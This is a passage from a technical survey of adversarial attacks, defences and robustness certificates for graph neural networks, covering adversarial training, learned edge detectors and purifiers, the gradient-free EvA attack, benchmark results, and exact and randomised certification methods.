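| Model | Training | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Cora ML, clean | Cora ML, attacked |
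|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 48.5 |
| GCN | Self-training | 73.1 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 55.8 |
| GCN | Self-training and adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 83.7 | 59.4 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 81.7 | 65.5 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| GPRGNN | Self-training | 73.7 | 63.7 | 84.6 | 65.5 |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 83.3 | 74.4 |

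The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses 3.6 points on Citeseer and 8.9 on Cora ML, while the ordinary GCN loses 26.7 and 34.0. It also beats Soft-Median-GDC, the defence that did best under evasion in the 2022 study, and is about as accurate as the other models on clean graphs.

Adversarial training accounts for only part of this lead. Of GPRGNN's 24.8-point lead over the GCN on Citeseer, 5.5 points come from the change of model, 12.9 from self-training and 6.4 from adversarial training. On the other citation graphs, adversarial training adds 2.4 points for GPRGNN on Cora, 8.9 on Cora ML and 12.9 on PubMed. The smallest of these gains could be chance, because each graph has only three random splits and the standard errors reach about four points. The GCN gains only 1.7 points from adversarial training on Citeseer and 3.6 on Cora ML, which supports the idea that the defence needs a flexible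 model.

In this comparison, a GPRGNN with self-training alone was about as robust as Soft-Median-GDC, which had no self-training. Some of the final model's lead over Soft-Median-GDC may therefore come from the extra pseudo-labels.

Adversarial training also worked on graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes. Filters that delete edges between dissimilar nodes fail on these graphs. On Squirrel, one such graph, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the LR-BCD attack at the same budget from 28.4% to 33.8%, though clean accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.8%.

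A model trained against one kind of attack is less well protected against another. PR-BCD, which has no limit per node, reduced the accuracy of the GPRGNN in the last row of the table to 60.8% on Cora ML. A GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD kept 69.0% under the same attack. It also did slightly better under LR-BCD, at 76.7% compared with 74.4%, and its clean accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. Both of these smaller differences are within the experiment's uncertainty, but they weaken the case for the limit per node. A model that mostly disregarded nodes' direct neighbours was no less accurate on Cora ML than one that used them.

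The gains were much smaller on the large arXiv graph. Training against LR-BCD with a budget of 5% raised GPRGNN's accuracy under that attack by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but lowered its accuracy under PR-BCD by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Gosch and colleagues report a better result with a training budget of 10%, where an attacker needed twice as many changes to push the model's accuracy below that of an MLP. Self-training could not contribute because every label in arXiv's training set is known. The method is practical on a graph of this size, since one round of training took about ten seconds and less than 20 gigabytes of memory. The version by Xu and colleagues would have needed several terabytes.

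These accuracies are all upper bounds, and most were measured with the same family of gradient attacks used in training. An attacker who searches without gradients, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues later did, may find harmful graphs that neither the training nor the test included. Gosch and colleagues also found that certificates covered more nodes after adversarial training of GPRGNN, which is separate evidence that the gains are real. The training does not address poisoning, because it assumes that the defender starts with a clean graph. The experiments also did not cover changes to node features.

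### Graph transformers

If flexible models benefit most from adversarial training, graph transformers should do well. In these models, a node can draw on every other node in the graph, and the model learns how much weight to give each. Most of them take the edges into account through positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) attacked five such models and then tried adversarial training on one.

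Gradient-based attacks need a model that accepts fractional edges, and most graph transformers do not. Graphormer, for example, learns one number for each distance between two nodes and adds it to their attention score. It has a number for two steps and another for three, but none for 2.4. The researchers therefore built a relaxed copy of each model for the attacker to use. The copy's output had to match the original's on every real graph and change continuously between real graphs, and the copy had to take little extra time to run.

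For Graphormer, they treated an edge with value $p$ as having length $1/p$. A real edge has length 1, while an edge with a value of 0.1 has length 10 and rarely shortens a path. They then interpolated between the learned numbers for the two nearest whole distances. If $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the numbers for two and three steps, a distance of 2.4 gets

$$0.6\,b_2+0.4\,b_3.$$

Two other models, SAN and Polynormer, have attention layers in which a node looks only at its neighbours. There the researchers let every node take part but multiplied its share of the attention by $p$:

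$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{p_{ij}\,e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e^{w_{ik}}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the raw attention score. A pair with $p=0$ drops out, as it would in the original model. SAN and another model, GPS, also use eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Gradients through eigenvectors are unstable, as in the attack on SVD-GCN, so the researchers estimated how the eigenvectors of the clean graph would shift after a small change. The fifth model, GRIT, uses the probabilities of random walks, which already change smoothly with the edge values.

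The most realistic tests used two collections of news stories, politifact and gossipcop. Each story is a graph of the users who retweeted it, and the model has to decide whether the story is fake. The attacker could add real users from other graphs as new retweeters, but could not alter existing retweets. The altered graph had to remain a valid tree of retweets.

Some of the transformers were very fragile. On gossipcop, Graphormer classified 98% of the stories correctly before the attack and about 38% after changes equal to 10% of the edges, which is worse than guessing at random between the two classes. A random search lowered its accuracy only to 61.5%. Foth and colleagues sometimes halved a model's accuracy by changing just 2% of the edges. A GCN was considerably more robust than several of the transformers. On a different task, grouping the nodes of synthetic graphs into clusters, the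 transformers withstood small attacks better than ordinary GNNs.

SAN may be less robust than it looks, although it seemed to be an exception on the news stories. With the same 10% budget, the gradient attacks left it with at least 89.5% on gossipcop, but a random search got it down to 87.5%. A well-functioning gradient attack should not do worse than random search. On a collection of Reddit discussions, edges chosen to attack a GCN also harmed SAN more than the attack designed for SAN did.

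Foth and colleagues adversarially trained Graphormer, one of the weakest models in their tests. Running a full attack before every update would have taken too long, so they used a method from image classification called "free" adversarial training. It reuses each small batch of graphs several times, each time improving the attack by one step and updating the model. Training still took far more computation than usual, because the positional encodings must be recalculated for every altered graph.

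Graphormer became much more robust on both news collections and overtook an adversarially trained GCN by a wide margin, while the GCN hardly benefited. These tests avoid the flaw of the earlier studies because the test stories are separate graphs that the model has not seen in training. Foth and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's ability to learn which nodes to attend to. But learned attention does not seem to be enough by itself. In tests by Gosch and colleagues on Citeseer and Cora ML, GAT, a GNN that learns how much to attend to each neighbour, was no more robust than a GCN under LR-BCD after adversarial training.

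The evidence for transformers is also narrow. It covers one transformer and 50 test graphs from each of two collections of news stories, and the test attacks were the same kind as those used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes more generally that researchers have mostly applied adversarial training to particular datasets and types of GNN.

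## Later defences and stronger attacks, 2023 to 2026

Several defences published since 2023 replace the earlier fixed filters with parts that learn from data. Attackers no longer have a simple rule to get around, but they can still attack the learned parts, so these defences need adaptive tests as much as the older ones did. Most researchers rely on gradient attacks for such tests, but results from a new attack that uses no gradients show that gradient attacks miss many harmful graphs.

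### Learning to recognise false edges

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed GOOD-AT, a defence that trains detectors on the edges an attack adds. They first trained an ordinary GCN on the clean graph, then attacked it with projected gradient descent. This attack draws its final edges at random, so every run gives a different altered graph. On each altered graph, they trained a small network to tell the added edges from the original ones, using the GCN's output for the two end nodes and the nodes' own features. At test time, the defence deletes every edge that any detector flags and passes the remaining graph to the GCN. With 15% of Cora's edges changed, accuracy was 73.4% with five detectors and 76.8% with twenty. Using more than twenty did not help.

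Li and colleagues also attacked their own defence, giving the attacker access to all the detectors. One attack made only changes that the detectors could not identify. The other added the detectors' output to the attack's loss as a penalty. Trying to avoid detection made both attacks much weaker, even against an undefended GCN. Li and colleagues hypothesise, but have not proved, that attackers face a trade-off because the edges that do the most damage are also the least like real ones and so the easiest to detect.

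The argument has some merit for GOOD-AT itself. If all the false edges pass the detectors and no real edge is deleted, the GCN receives exactly the altered graph, so an attack that hardly harms an undefended GCN hardly harms the defended one either. But the detectors use the GCN's output on the altered graph, so a false edge can change the score of a real edge nearby, and an attacker could try to make the defence delete that real edge. An attack designed only to avoid detection does not search for such cases. To find them, an attacker would have to maximise the errors of the whole system, including the detectors, using either gradients or the gradient-free search recommended in the 2022 procedure.

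The trade-off also does not hold for every defence. In Li and colleagues' transfer experiment on Cora, the undefended GCN had an RAUC of 0.58 on the evasion graphs that had broken SVD-GCN in the 2022 study, close to the 0.61 it would score if attacks had no effect.

On the graphs of the 2022 unit test, GOOD-AT's RAUC under evasion stayed between 0.54 and 0.58, while the GCN's fell as low as 0.32. The GCN scored 0.21 in the 2022 study, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable. The attacked graphs were all made before GOOD-AT, so they test it only against attacks transferred from other models. The test was also transductive, so the detectors trained on genuine edges that included those of the test nodes, and they may have partly memorised the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues found the same flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. Li and colleagues also ran a test that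 hid the test nodes from both the GCN and the detectors, and they report that GOOD-AT again beat the other defences.

Li and colleagues use a different method against poisoning. An MLP, which false edges cannot affect, predicts labels for the test nodes, and the GNN trains on the most confident of these predictions. They also cut all links between training and test nodes. This works because existing poisoning attacks make most of their changes around the training nodes. They concede that an attacker could easily evade this defence by spreading the changes over the whole graph, though they found that this made the attack much less effective.

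### Repairing or enlarging the graph

GOOD-AT's detectors depend on the output of one classifier. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that such output is a poor guide to how false edges differ from real ones. They train a separate network, a purifier, without class labels. They flip many random edges in the training graph and train the purifier to reconstruct the original. Any GNN can then classify the repaired graph.

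The purifier works in small steps. If $G^{(t)}$ is the graph after $t$ steps and $f$ is the purifier, the next graph is

$$G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)}+\alpha\,\big(f(G^{(t)})-G^{(t)}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size of at most 1. Suppose a false edge starts with the value 1, the purifier always returns 40% of an edge's current value, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The edge's value then falls to 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34, and continues towards zero. Lee and Park prove that the process settles on a stable graph, provided that the purifier always brings similar graphs closer together. The theorem does not guarantee that the classifier will be right about the graph on which the process settles. An attacker who knows the purifier would look for changes that lead it to a harmful one.

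By the 2022 standard, that attacker should optimise the edges through all the purification steps and the classifier together. Long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode, as Athalye and colleagues found with image defences, so a failed direct gradient attack would be weak evidence of robustness. A better test would choose edges using a shortened chain, or search without gradients, and then test them against the full defence. Lee and Park report better robustness than earlier defences on a range of datasets and attacks. They consider only evasion and keep the validation and test nodes out of training, so the purifier cannot memorise those nodes' edges.

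*RGDM* describes a defence against poisoning that leaves the false edges in place. A generator trained on the attacked graph produces new labelled nodes with their own edges, and an existing GNN then trains on the enlarged graph. The generator learns during its own training to ignore suspicious edges, so that it does not copy the attack. Part of the effect comes from dilution, as 785 extra edges on Citeseer reduce the density of false changes from 25% to about 20.6%.

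The RGDM paper includes an adaptive attack in its experiments and concludes that the gains over a strong existing defence are modest but consistent. Its theorem covers a simple linear classifier on the generator's internal representation, and the paper states that this is no guarantee for the full system. A complete adaptive attack would have to work backwards through the training of the classifier, the sampling of new nodes and the training of the generator. The generator decides whether to keep each edge by a yes-or-no rule, which has no useful gradient, so RGDM replaces the rule's gradient with a smooth approximation during training. An attacker can use the same approximation, which solves one part of the problem.

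*GPromptShield* protects graph prompt tuning, in which the owner trains a GNN once, freezes it, and adapts it to a new task by learning small vectors to add to the nodes' features. The defence adds special vectors to nodes that may be under attack, which are those with few links, those that differ from their neighbours, and those at either end of an edge that GOOD-AT's detectors flag. The paper considers a poisoning attacker who does not know the model and an adaptive attacker who knows everything about it. However, it explains adaptive attacks by reference to those designed for seven categories of earlier defence, and graphs made to attack those defences are only transfer attacks when used against GPromptShield.

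An attack designed for GPromptShield could exploit its fixed thresholds. False edges between similar nodes would pass the similarity check, as they do with Jaccard-GCN. Adding edges to a node that has few can also take it out of the group that receives the extra protection.

### Why gradients miss combinations of flips

Even a careful adaptive attack can fail if it relies on gradients, because a gradient describes the effect of each edge separately. For example, a target paper might have a score of 1, a second paper 0.5 and a third −4, with no links between them. The model classifies the target correctly if its final score is positive. The defence deletes any direct link between the target and the third paper because they have no words in common, but it keeps links from either of them to the second paper, which is similar enough to both.

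Let $a$ be the value of the edge between the target and the second paper, and $b$ the value of the edge between the second and third papers. Suppose the GNN has two layers, and in each one a paper adds its neighbours' scores to its own. Leaving out the usual weights, the target's final score is

$$1+a+a^2-4ab.$$

Adding only the first edge raises the score from 1 to 3, which helps the defender. Adding only the second leaves it at 1, because the third paper still has no path to the target. Adding both lowers it to −1, which makes the prediction wrong.

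At $a=b=0$, the gradient is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Judged by the gradient, flipping the first edge is counterproductive and flipping the second is irrelevant, so projected gradient descent starting from the clean graph never moves. All the damage comes from the product $ab$, whose gradient is zero at this point. Computing every such interaction would be impractical, since even the smaller version of Cora ML has nearly five trillion pairs of possible flips.

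### EvA: evolving sets of flips

EvA, the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, tests whole sets of flips on the actual model. Each candidate attack is a list of node pairs to flip, no longer than the budget allows. The search starts with 1,024 random lists and repeats these steps, usually 500 times:

1. Apply each list to the clean graph, run the model, and record its accuracy on the test nodes.
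2. Keep the lists that gave the lowest accuracy.
3. Choose parents for new lists by drawing two lists at random and taking the more damaging one.
4. Combine two parents by cutting their lists at random places and joining parts of each. With one cut, the lists (p, q, r, s) and (t, u, v, w) can produce (p, q, v, w).
5. Replace each flip in the new lists with a random one, with a probability of 1%.

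In the three-paper example, a list that contains only the edge between the second and third papers does not weaken the attack, so the search can keep it. If a later replacement or combination adds the other edge, accuracy drops and the search keeps both edges.

A genetic attack from 2018 had done worse than gradient attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues made two main changes to this kind of search in their attack, EvA. They used accuracy itself as the objective instead of a loss, and they restricted new flips to pairs that include a test node the model still classifies correctly. On Cora ML, a GCN started at 81.1% accuracy. With a 10% budget, the search reduced this to 76.9% without either change, 68.8% with restricted flips, 48.3% with accuracy as the objective, and 42.0% with both. Most of the improvement came from the objective, because accuracy doesn't change when a node that is already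 misclassified gets a worse margin. The tanh margin also changes little in such cases, but PR-BCD, a gradient attack that uses it, still did much less damage than EvA. The researchers suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck on solutions that it cannot improve with small steps.

EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack. On Cora ML with a 5% budget, the GCN's accuracy was 66.5% under PR-BCD and 53.0% under EvA. The budget is a share of the test nodes' links only, so 5% is roughly 80 flips if these nodes have the average number of links. EvA caused about 80 new errors.

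The results for single targets support the explanation about combinations. PR-BCD was better when the attacker could change only one edge, but EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten changes on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed to break 16 nodes and EvA failed to break two. EvA used the tanh margin for these attacks because the accuracy on one node is either 0 or 1, which doesn't show whether an attack is close to succeeding.

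EvA's memory use grows with the budget rather than with the square of the number of nodes, but the number of possible lists still becomes enormous on large graphs. On the arXiv graph, plain EvA did slightly worse than PR-BCD with a 1% budget. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then divided the test nodes into groups and attacked one group after another. With a 10% budget, this lowered the GCN's accuracy from 63.5% to 47.6%. Dividing the nodes also made PR-BCD much stronger, though EvA remained the stronger attack.

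### Defended models under EvA

EvA needs only a model's predictions, so an attacker can adapt it to a new defence without repairing gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested it on Soft-Median-GDC and on adversarially trained models in an inductive setting. The table shows accuracy on Cora ML with a 10% attack budget. LR-BCD does the least damage, partly because it must also limit the changes at each node.

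| Model | Training | LR-BCD | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 64.4 | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| GCN | Against PR-BCD | 69.4 | 64.1 | 49.1 |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 62.6 | 57.9 | 42.2 |
| GPRGNN | Against LR-BCD | 71.3 | 66.9 | 56.6 |

The gradient attacks overstated the accuracy of every model, but adversarial training did improve robustness. GPRGNN gained about nine points from it under both gradient attacks and 14 under EvA. The figures for GPRGNN without adversarial training vary considerably between data splits, so the exact size of this gain is uncertain. Training against EvA also helped, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not consider the extra robustness significant.

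Soft-Median-GDC also kept an advantage over many other models, including some defended ones. Their accuracy fell below that of an MLP at a budget of about 5%, while Soft-Median-GDC's fell that far only at 20% or more. EvA still did considerably more damage to it than PR-BCD did.

These tests cover only changes made after training. Using EvA for poisoning would mean training a separate model for every candidate, and a normal run evaluates about half a million of them. The attack can also be used for other goals, such as reducing the number of nodes that a certificate covers.

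### How much a real attacker knows

Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that EvA needs more queries than some attackers could make. Few attackers, for example, could run half a million queries on a bank's fraud detector. EvA also needs the correct labels of the nodes it attacks to measure accuracy. Attacks that use gradients need fewer runs but require the model's parameters. If hardly any attackers have this kind of access, a defence that stops less informed ones may be worth using even if an adaptive attack would break it.

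Ngo and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark for a grey-box attacker, who uses the same substitute model against every defence. The benchmark covers seven attacks on six datasets, with more than 453,000 experiments. The team tuned each model on clean data before attacking it, and included a deliberately simple attack that chooses edges by the nodes' features and number of links. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified on Cora after one edge change.

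| Model | When the graph changes | Six optimised attacks | Simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | After training | 26–32 | 13 |
| GNNGuard | After training | 7–8 | 6 |
| GCN | Before training | 29–33 | 15 |
| GNNGuard | Before training | 7–10 | 7 |

These results are consistent with the 2022 study, in which GNNGuard failed only against attacks designed for it. The benchmark's attackers choose edges that would harm their substitute model, and GNNGuard filters out many such edges. The figures of 7% to 8% measure how often these edges succeed, and others might succeed more often.

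The column for the simple attack supports this reading. Against the GCN, the optimised attacks were about twice as effective as the simple one, but against GNNGuard they were hardly better. On PubMed, the simple attack did more damage to GNNGuard than any other attack. The attackers evidently learned little about GNNGuard's weaknesses from the optimisation.

Ngo and colleagues did try a version of PR-BCD that attacks the defended model directly, and found only marginal differences from the version that uses a substitute model. PR-BCD depends on gradients, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had to adjust GNNGuard's threshold and one of its constants before its gradients were reliable. The benchmark leaves out attacks tailored to a defence in this way, so the small difference does not show how effective a tailored attack could be.

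An attacker may also not need to know which defence is in use, because poisoned graphs can transfer well between defences. In Li and colleagues' transfer experiment on Cora, GNNGuard had an RAUC of 0.30 on graphs poisoned to attack a GCN, but only 0.18 on graphs poisoned to attack ProGNN. That is about the same as the 0.19 it had under the attack designed for GNNGuard. Testing a defence only on graphs poisoned to attack a GCN can therefore underestimate the damage an attacker could do, even without knowing the defence.

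The same caution applies to newer defences that did well in the benchmark, such as RUNG, a 2024 defence that changes how a GNN combines neighbours. On Squirrel, which is not homophilic, one change after training made a GCN misclassify up to 70% of targets, while RUNG misclassified less than 3%. When the change came before training, RUNG misclassified up to 21%. None of these attacks was designed to exploit RUNG's mechanism.

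### Which nodes the attacker is asked to break

Ngo and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose targets. Many follow Nettack's selection, which ignores how many links a node has and so may include few well-connected nodes. The benchmark instead uses 50 targets per experiment: ten nodes each with the most links, the fewest links, the largest margins and the smallest margins, plus ten chosen at random. Choosing targets by their number of links made attacks much less successful, even against undefended models.

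Ten of the 50 targets have the most links in the test set and ten have the fewest. This selection makes the results more varied, but the overall percentage depends on how the researchers mixed the groups, so it does not estimate the result for a typical node. The benchmark also provides separate results for each group, which are more informative. Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences could concentrate on nodes with few links instead of treating all nodes alike.

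The effect of links is hard to study on larger graphs because many attacks cannot run on them. On the arXiv graph, only three of the seven attacks and two undefended models finished within the benchmark's 120-hour limit. The strongest of these attacks made a GCN misclassify 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five.

Well-connected nodes may also look stronger than they are because of the attacks researchers use. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared the changes made by EvA and PR-BCD and found that both attacks used most of their budget on nodes with few links. But EvA, the more damaging attack, used more of its budget than PR-BCD did on nodes with many links and on nodes with large margins.

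## Certificates against changes made after training, 2019 to 2026

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, called the contest over heuristic defences a "cat-and-mouse game" and proposed proofs instead. For a trained model and a target node of class $y$, such a proof concerns the lowest margin on any graph $\tilde{G}$ within the budget:

$$m^*=\min_{\tilde{G}}\ \min_{c\neq y}\big(\text{score}_y(\tilde{G})-\text{score}_c(\tilde{G})\big).$$

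Computing $m^*$ exactly is as hard as finding the best possible attack, so most certificates use a lower bound on it. A node is certified if this bound is positive.

The certificates in this section apply to evasion. Some calculate bounds from the model's weights, and others run the model on many altered or partial graphs and count votes.

### Relaxing the network

The first certificate for a GNN covers changes to features. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) considered an attacker who adds or removes words in the target paper or in papers that influence it. The edges stay the same, so each neighbour's weight in the GCN is constant. The only obstacle to a certificate is then the non-linear function $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

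For each number $x$ that enters $\sigma$, the researchers first compute a lowest value $R$ and a highest value $S$ over all permitted changes. In the first layer they do this by ranking the words by how far each could move $x$ and adding up the largest effects that the budget allows. If $R$ and $S$ are both positive, $\sigma$ leaves $x$ as it is. If both are negative, the output is always zero. An approximation is necessary only when $R$ is negative and $S$ is positive. In that case, the output $h$ no longer has to equal $\max(x,0)$ but may take any value that satisfies

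$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le \frac{S\,(x-R)}{S-R}.$$

These three lines form a triangle around the true curve. With $R=-1$ and $S=3$, for example, an input of 0 should give 0, but the relaxed network may output anything from 0 to 0.75.

The attacker has more freedom in the relaxed network than in the real one, so the lowest margin there cannot be higher than $m^*$. This margin is also much easier to find, because all the constraints are now linear and the search becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Zügner and Günnemann also let words be partly present, and proved that this does not weaken the result. However, an attacker in the relaxed network can combine outputs from many parts of the network that the real network could not produce, so the lowest relaxed margin may be negative even though no real attack exists.

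Solving a linear program for every node would still be slow, but each program has a dual, a matching maximisation problem. Any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum, so even a rough guess can give a valid certificate. The researchers' default guess takes about as much computation as running the GNN once per class. On average, it certified only 0.5 fewer word changes than optimising the dual on Cora-ML, 0.2 fewer on Citeseer and 2.3 fewer on PubMed.

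The dual solution also indicates which words are most worth changing. Running the real GCN with those changes shows whether the attack succeeds. It does for many nodes that have no certificate, which proves that they are not robust. With ordinary training, at most 30% of the nodes were neither certified nor successfully attacked at any budget.

Zügner and Günnemann then used the bound in training. They penalised every labelled node whose lower bound on the margin was too small. A second version also penalised unlabelled nodes, using the model's own predictions as labels. Unlike the attacks in adversarial training, this bound may overstate the danger but never understates it, so a node with no penalty is certainly robust. The table shows the percentage of nodes certified against 12 word changes.

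| Graph | Ordinary training | Penalty on labelled nodes | Penalty on all nodes | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary and with penalty on all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 17 | 54 | 76 | 67 and 68 |
| Cora-ML | 54 | 74 | 91 | 83 and 83 |
| PubMed | 15 | 62 | 63 | 86 and 86 |

The method behind this gain reduced accuracy very little. However, the researchers used the same unlabelled nodes in the penalty that they later certified. The proofs are valid for those nodes, but the extra 17 to 22 points on Cora-ML and Citeseer may not carry over to new papers. Gosch and colleagues found a related problem in tests of adversarial training.

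Later work refined this approach. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the relaxation to cases where adding a feature counts differently towards the attacker's limit than removing one. It also notes that the relaxation is always at least as strong as interval bound propagation, a simpler method that passes only the lowest and highest values from layer to layer. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) instead encloses the possible hidden values in polyhedra, regions bounded by linear inequalities.

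Changes to edges are harder to bound. In a two-layer GCN, the weight of an edge multiplies values that depend on other edges, so the attacker's choices appear in products and the problem is no longer linear. Zügner and Günnemann published a certificate for this case in 2020. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, it uses bilinear programming, a method for problems that contain such products.

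### An exact answer for PageRank models

Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided these products by choosing a different model. In their version of a GNN named PPNP, an MLP first converts each node's features into class scores $H$ without using the edges. The final scores of node $v$ are a weighted average of the scores of all nodes. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which imagines a walker who starts at $v$, follows a random link with probability $\alpha$ at each step, and otherwise jumps back to $v$. The weight $\pi_v(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$, and the margin between classes $y$ and $c$ is

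$$\sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}\big).$$

Changing edges affects only $\pi_v$. If we treat the difference in brackets as a reward that the walker collects at each visit to $u$, the attacker tries to redirect the walker to minimise the average reward.

Suppose a target has a reward of 0.5 and links to two papers with a reward of 1 each, which link only back to the target. With $\alpha=0.85$, the walker spends 54% of the time at the target and 46% at its neighbours, so the margin is about 0.73. The attacker may change only the target's outgoing links, and the only other paper available has a reward of −3 and also links only to the target. Adding a link to it lowers the average reward of the neighbours to −1/3 and the margin to 0.12. Deleting one of the two original links leaves the margin at 0.73. The margin stays positive in both cases, so the target is robust to any single change.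 With two changes, the attacker can add the link and delete an original one, which lowers the margin to −0.19.

Real graphs have far too many combinations to list this way. But finding the best links for a walker is a well-studied problem, and an algorithm called policy iteration solves it exactly if each node has its own budget and the graph as a whole has none. The algorithm starts from any set of flips and computes the expected future reward from every node. At each node, it then selects the flips that lower the reward most, up to that node's budget. It repeats both steps until the selected flips stop changing. Bojchevski and Günnemann proved that the final graph is the worst one possible.

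The worst graph for a given pair of classes is the same for every target node, so 49 runs are enough to certify every node in a graph with seven classes. One run took a few seconds with 10,000 edges that the attacker could change. Because the answer is exact, every node without a certificate is vulnerable.

Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The researchers relaxed it to a linear program, as Zügner and Günnemann had done for features, and obtained a lower bound. They tested it only for deletions.

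Adding the worst margin to the training loss raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13%. Lowering $\alpha$ also made the model much more robust, because the walker then spends more time at the target and less at nodes an attacker can choose. This change reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. The main limitation is that the proof requires the margin to be linear in $\pi_v$, so it covers PPNP and some older methods that spread labels or features along edges, but not the GCN.

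### Exact verification with a solver

A trained GNN is a fixed list of equations, so a general-purpose solver can check it exhaustively against every allowed attack. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) does this for GNNs that add up the values of a node's neighbours. Each edge that the attacker may delete becomes a yes-or-no variable, and the solver looks for a graph within the budget on which a wrong class scores at least as high as the predicted one. The prediction for a node is vulnerable if the solver finds such a graph and robust if it proves that none exists. A node stays undecided only if the solver runs out of time.

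The solver divides the problem into cases, such as the graphs with and without a particular edge, and discards a case once the bounds on the hidden values rule out an attack. Tighter bounds let it discard cases sooner. Suppose a node sums the values 1, 1, 2 and 3 from its four neighbours, and the attacker has a budget of one edge deletion. Bounds that ignore the budget allow any sum from 0 to 7. Including the budget raises the lower bound to 4, because the worst single deletion removes the 3. The 2024 method likewise derives its bounds from the graph's structure and the budget.

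*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) added similar bounds for GNNs that take the mean or maximum over neighbours. Its verifier, GNNev, also avoids encoding the whole network when it can. It starts with the last layer, which involves only the target node and its direct neighbours, and lets their values vary freely within their bounds. If no attack is possible even then, the node is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the previous layer and its additional nodes, then calls the solver again. This saves time because a node in a large graph may have few direct neighbours but very many nodes within three steps.

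On three-layer GNNs with an attacker who could delete two edges, GNNev took at most 40 seconds per node on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer. The 2024 verifier failed to finish five CiteSeer nodes within five minutes. These runs tested only whether one particular wrong class could overtake the predicted class. Liu and colleagues chose this weaker test because the 2024 verifier used it. They tested robustness against all wrong classes in separate experiments, which included 1,000 randomly chosen nodes from each of two larger fraud-detection datasets, Amazon and Yelp.

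An exact verifier also shows the most that an attack can achieve. One feature in the Amazon data is the length of a user's name, which a fraudster can easily change. By varying only this feature between 1 and 10, GNNev changed the predictions of a GNN that averages over neighbours for 29.1% of the nodes, and no other attack on the feature within this range could raise that figure.

Insertions remain the main difficulty. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may change, so Liu and colleagues allowed insertions only from a small sample of pairs at each node, and their proof does not cover inserting an edge between any other pair. Covering every possible insertion in a graph of 2,708 papers would take about 2,700 variables for the target's possible new neighbours alone. Most attacks on citation graphs consist largely of insertions, so a proof that covers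 only deletions leaves out the more common kind of change.

A newer verifier, in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025), replaces the general solver with quick partial checks designed for GNNs and a simple search for successful attacks. The experiments include Cora and CiteSeer with a budget of ten changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier is faster than GNNev, but point out that it handles only edge changes and cannot produce a record of its proof for others to check.

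### Voting over random copies

All these methods depend on the equations of a particular kind of GNN, whereas randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The owner makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, runs the GNN on each, and returns the class predicted most often for the target. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original GNN's prediction. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) adapted the method to graphs, and *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) developed a similar certificate for classifying nodes and whole graphs.

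Earlier smoothing methods for yes-or-no data flipped every entry with the same probability, which ruins the data in a sparse graph. Flipping each pair of nodes in Cora-ML with a probability of 1% would give every paper about 28 false links, compared with about six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore used separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges, and the simplest version of their method only deletes edges.

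Suppose the noise deletes each edge independently with probability $p$, and the GNN assigns at least a fraction $q$ of the noisy copies of the clean graph to the top class.

**Insertions.** An attacker inserts $r$ edges. The noise deletes all of them again with probability $p^r$, and a copy in which this happens is no different from a random copy of the clean graph. In such copies, the top class therefore wins at least a share $q$ of the votes. In the worst case, the GNN is wrong whenever at least one inserted edge survives. The top class then still receives at least $p^r q$ of all votes and keeps its majority if

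$$p^r q>\tfrac12.$$

**Deletions.** An attacker deletes $r$ edges. This time it helps to begin with the copies of the clean graph. In a share $p^r$ of them, the noise happens to delete the same $r$ edges, and these copies look just like random copies of the attacked graph. The top class loses at most a share $1-q$ of the votes on the clean graph. In the worst case, all these losses fall within the copies that lack the $r$ edges, so the share of lost votes on the attacked graph is at most $(1-q)/p^r$. This is less than half if

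$$p^r>2(1-q).$$

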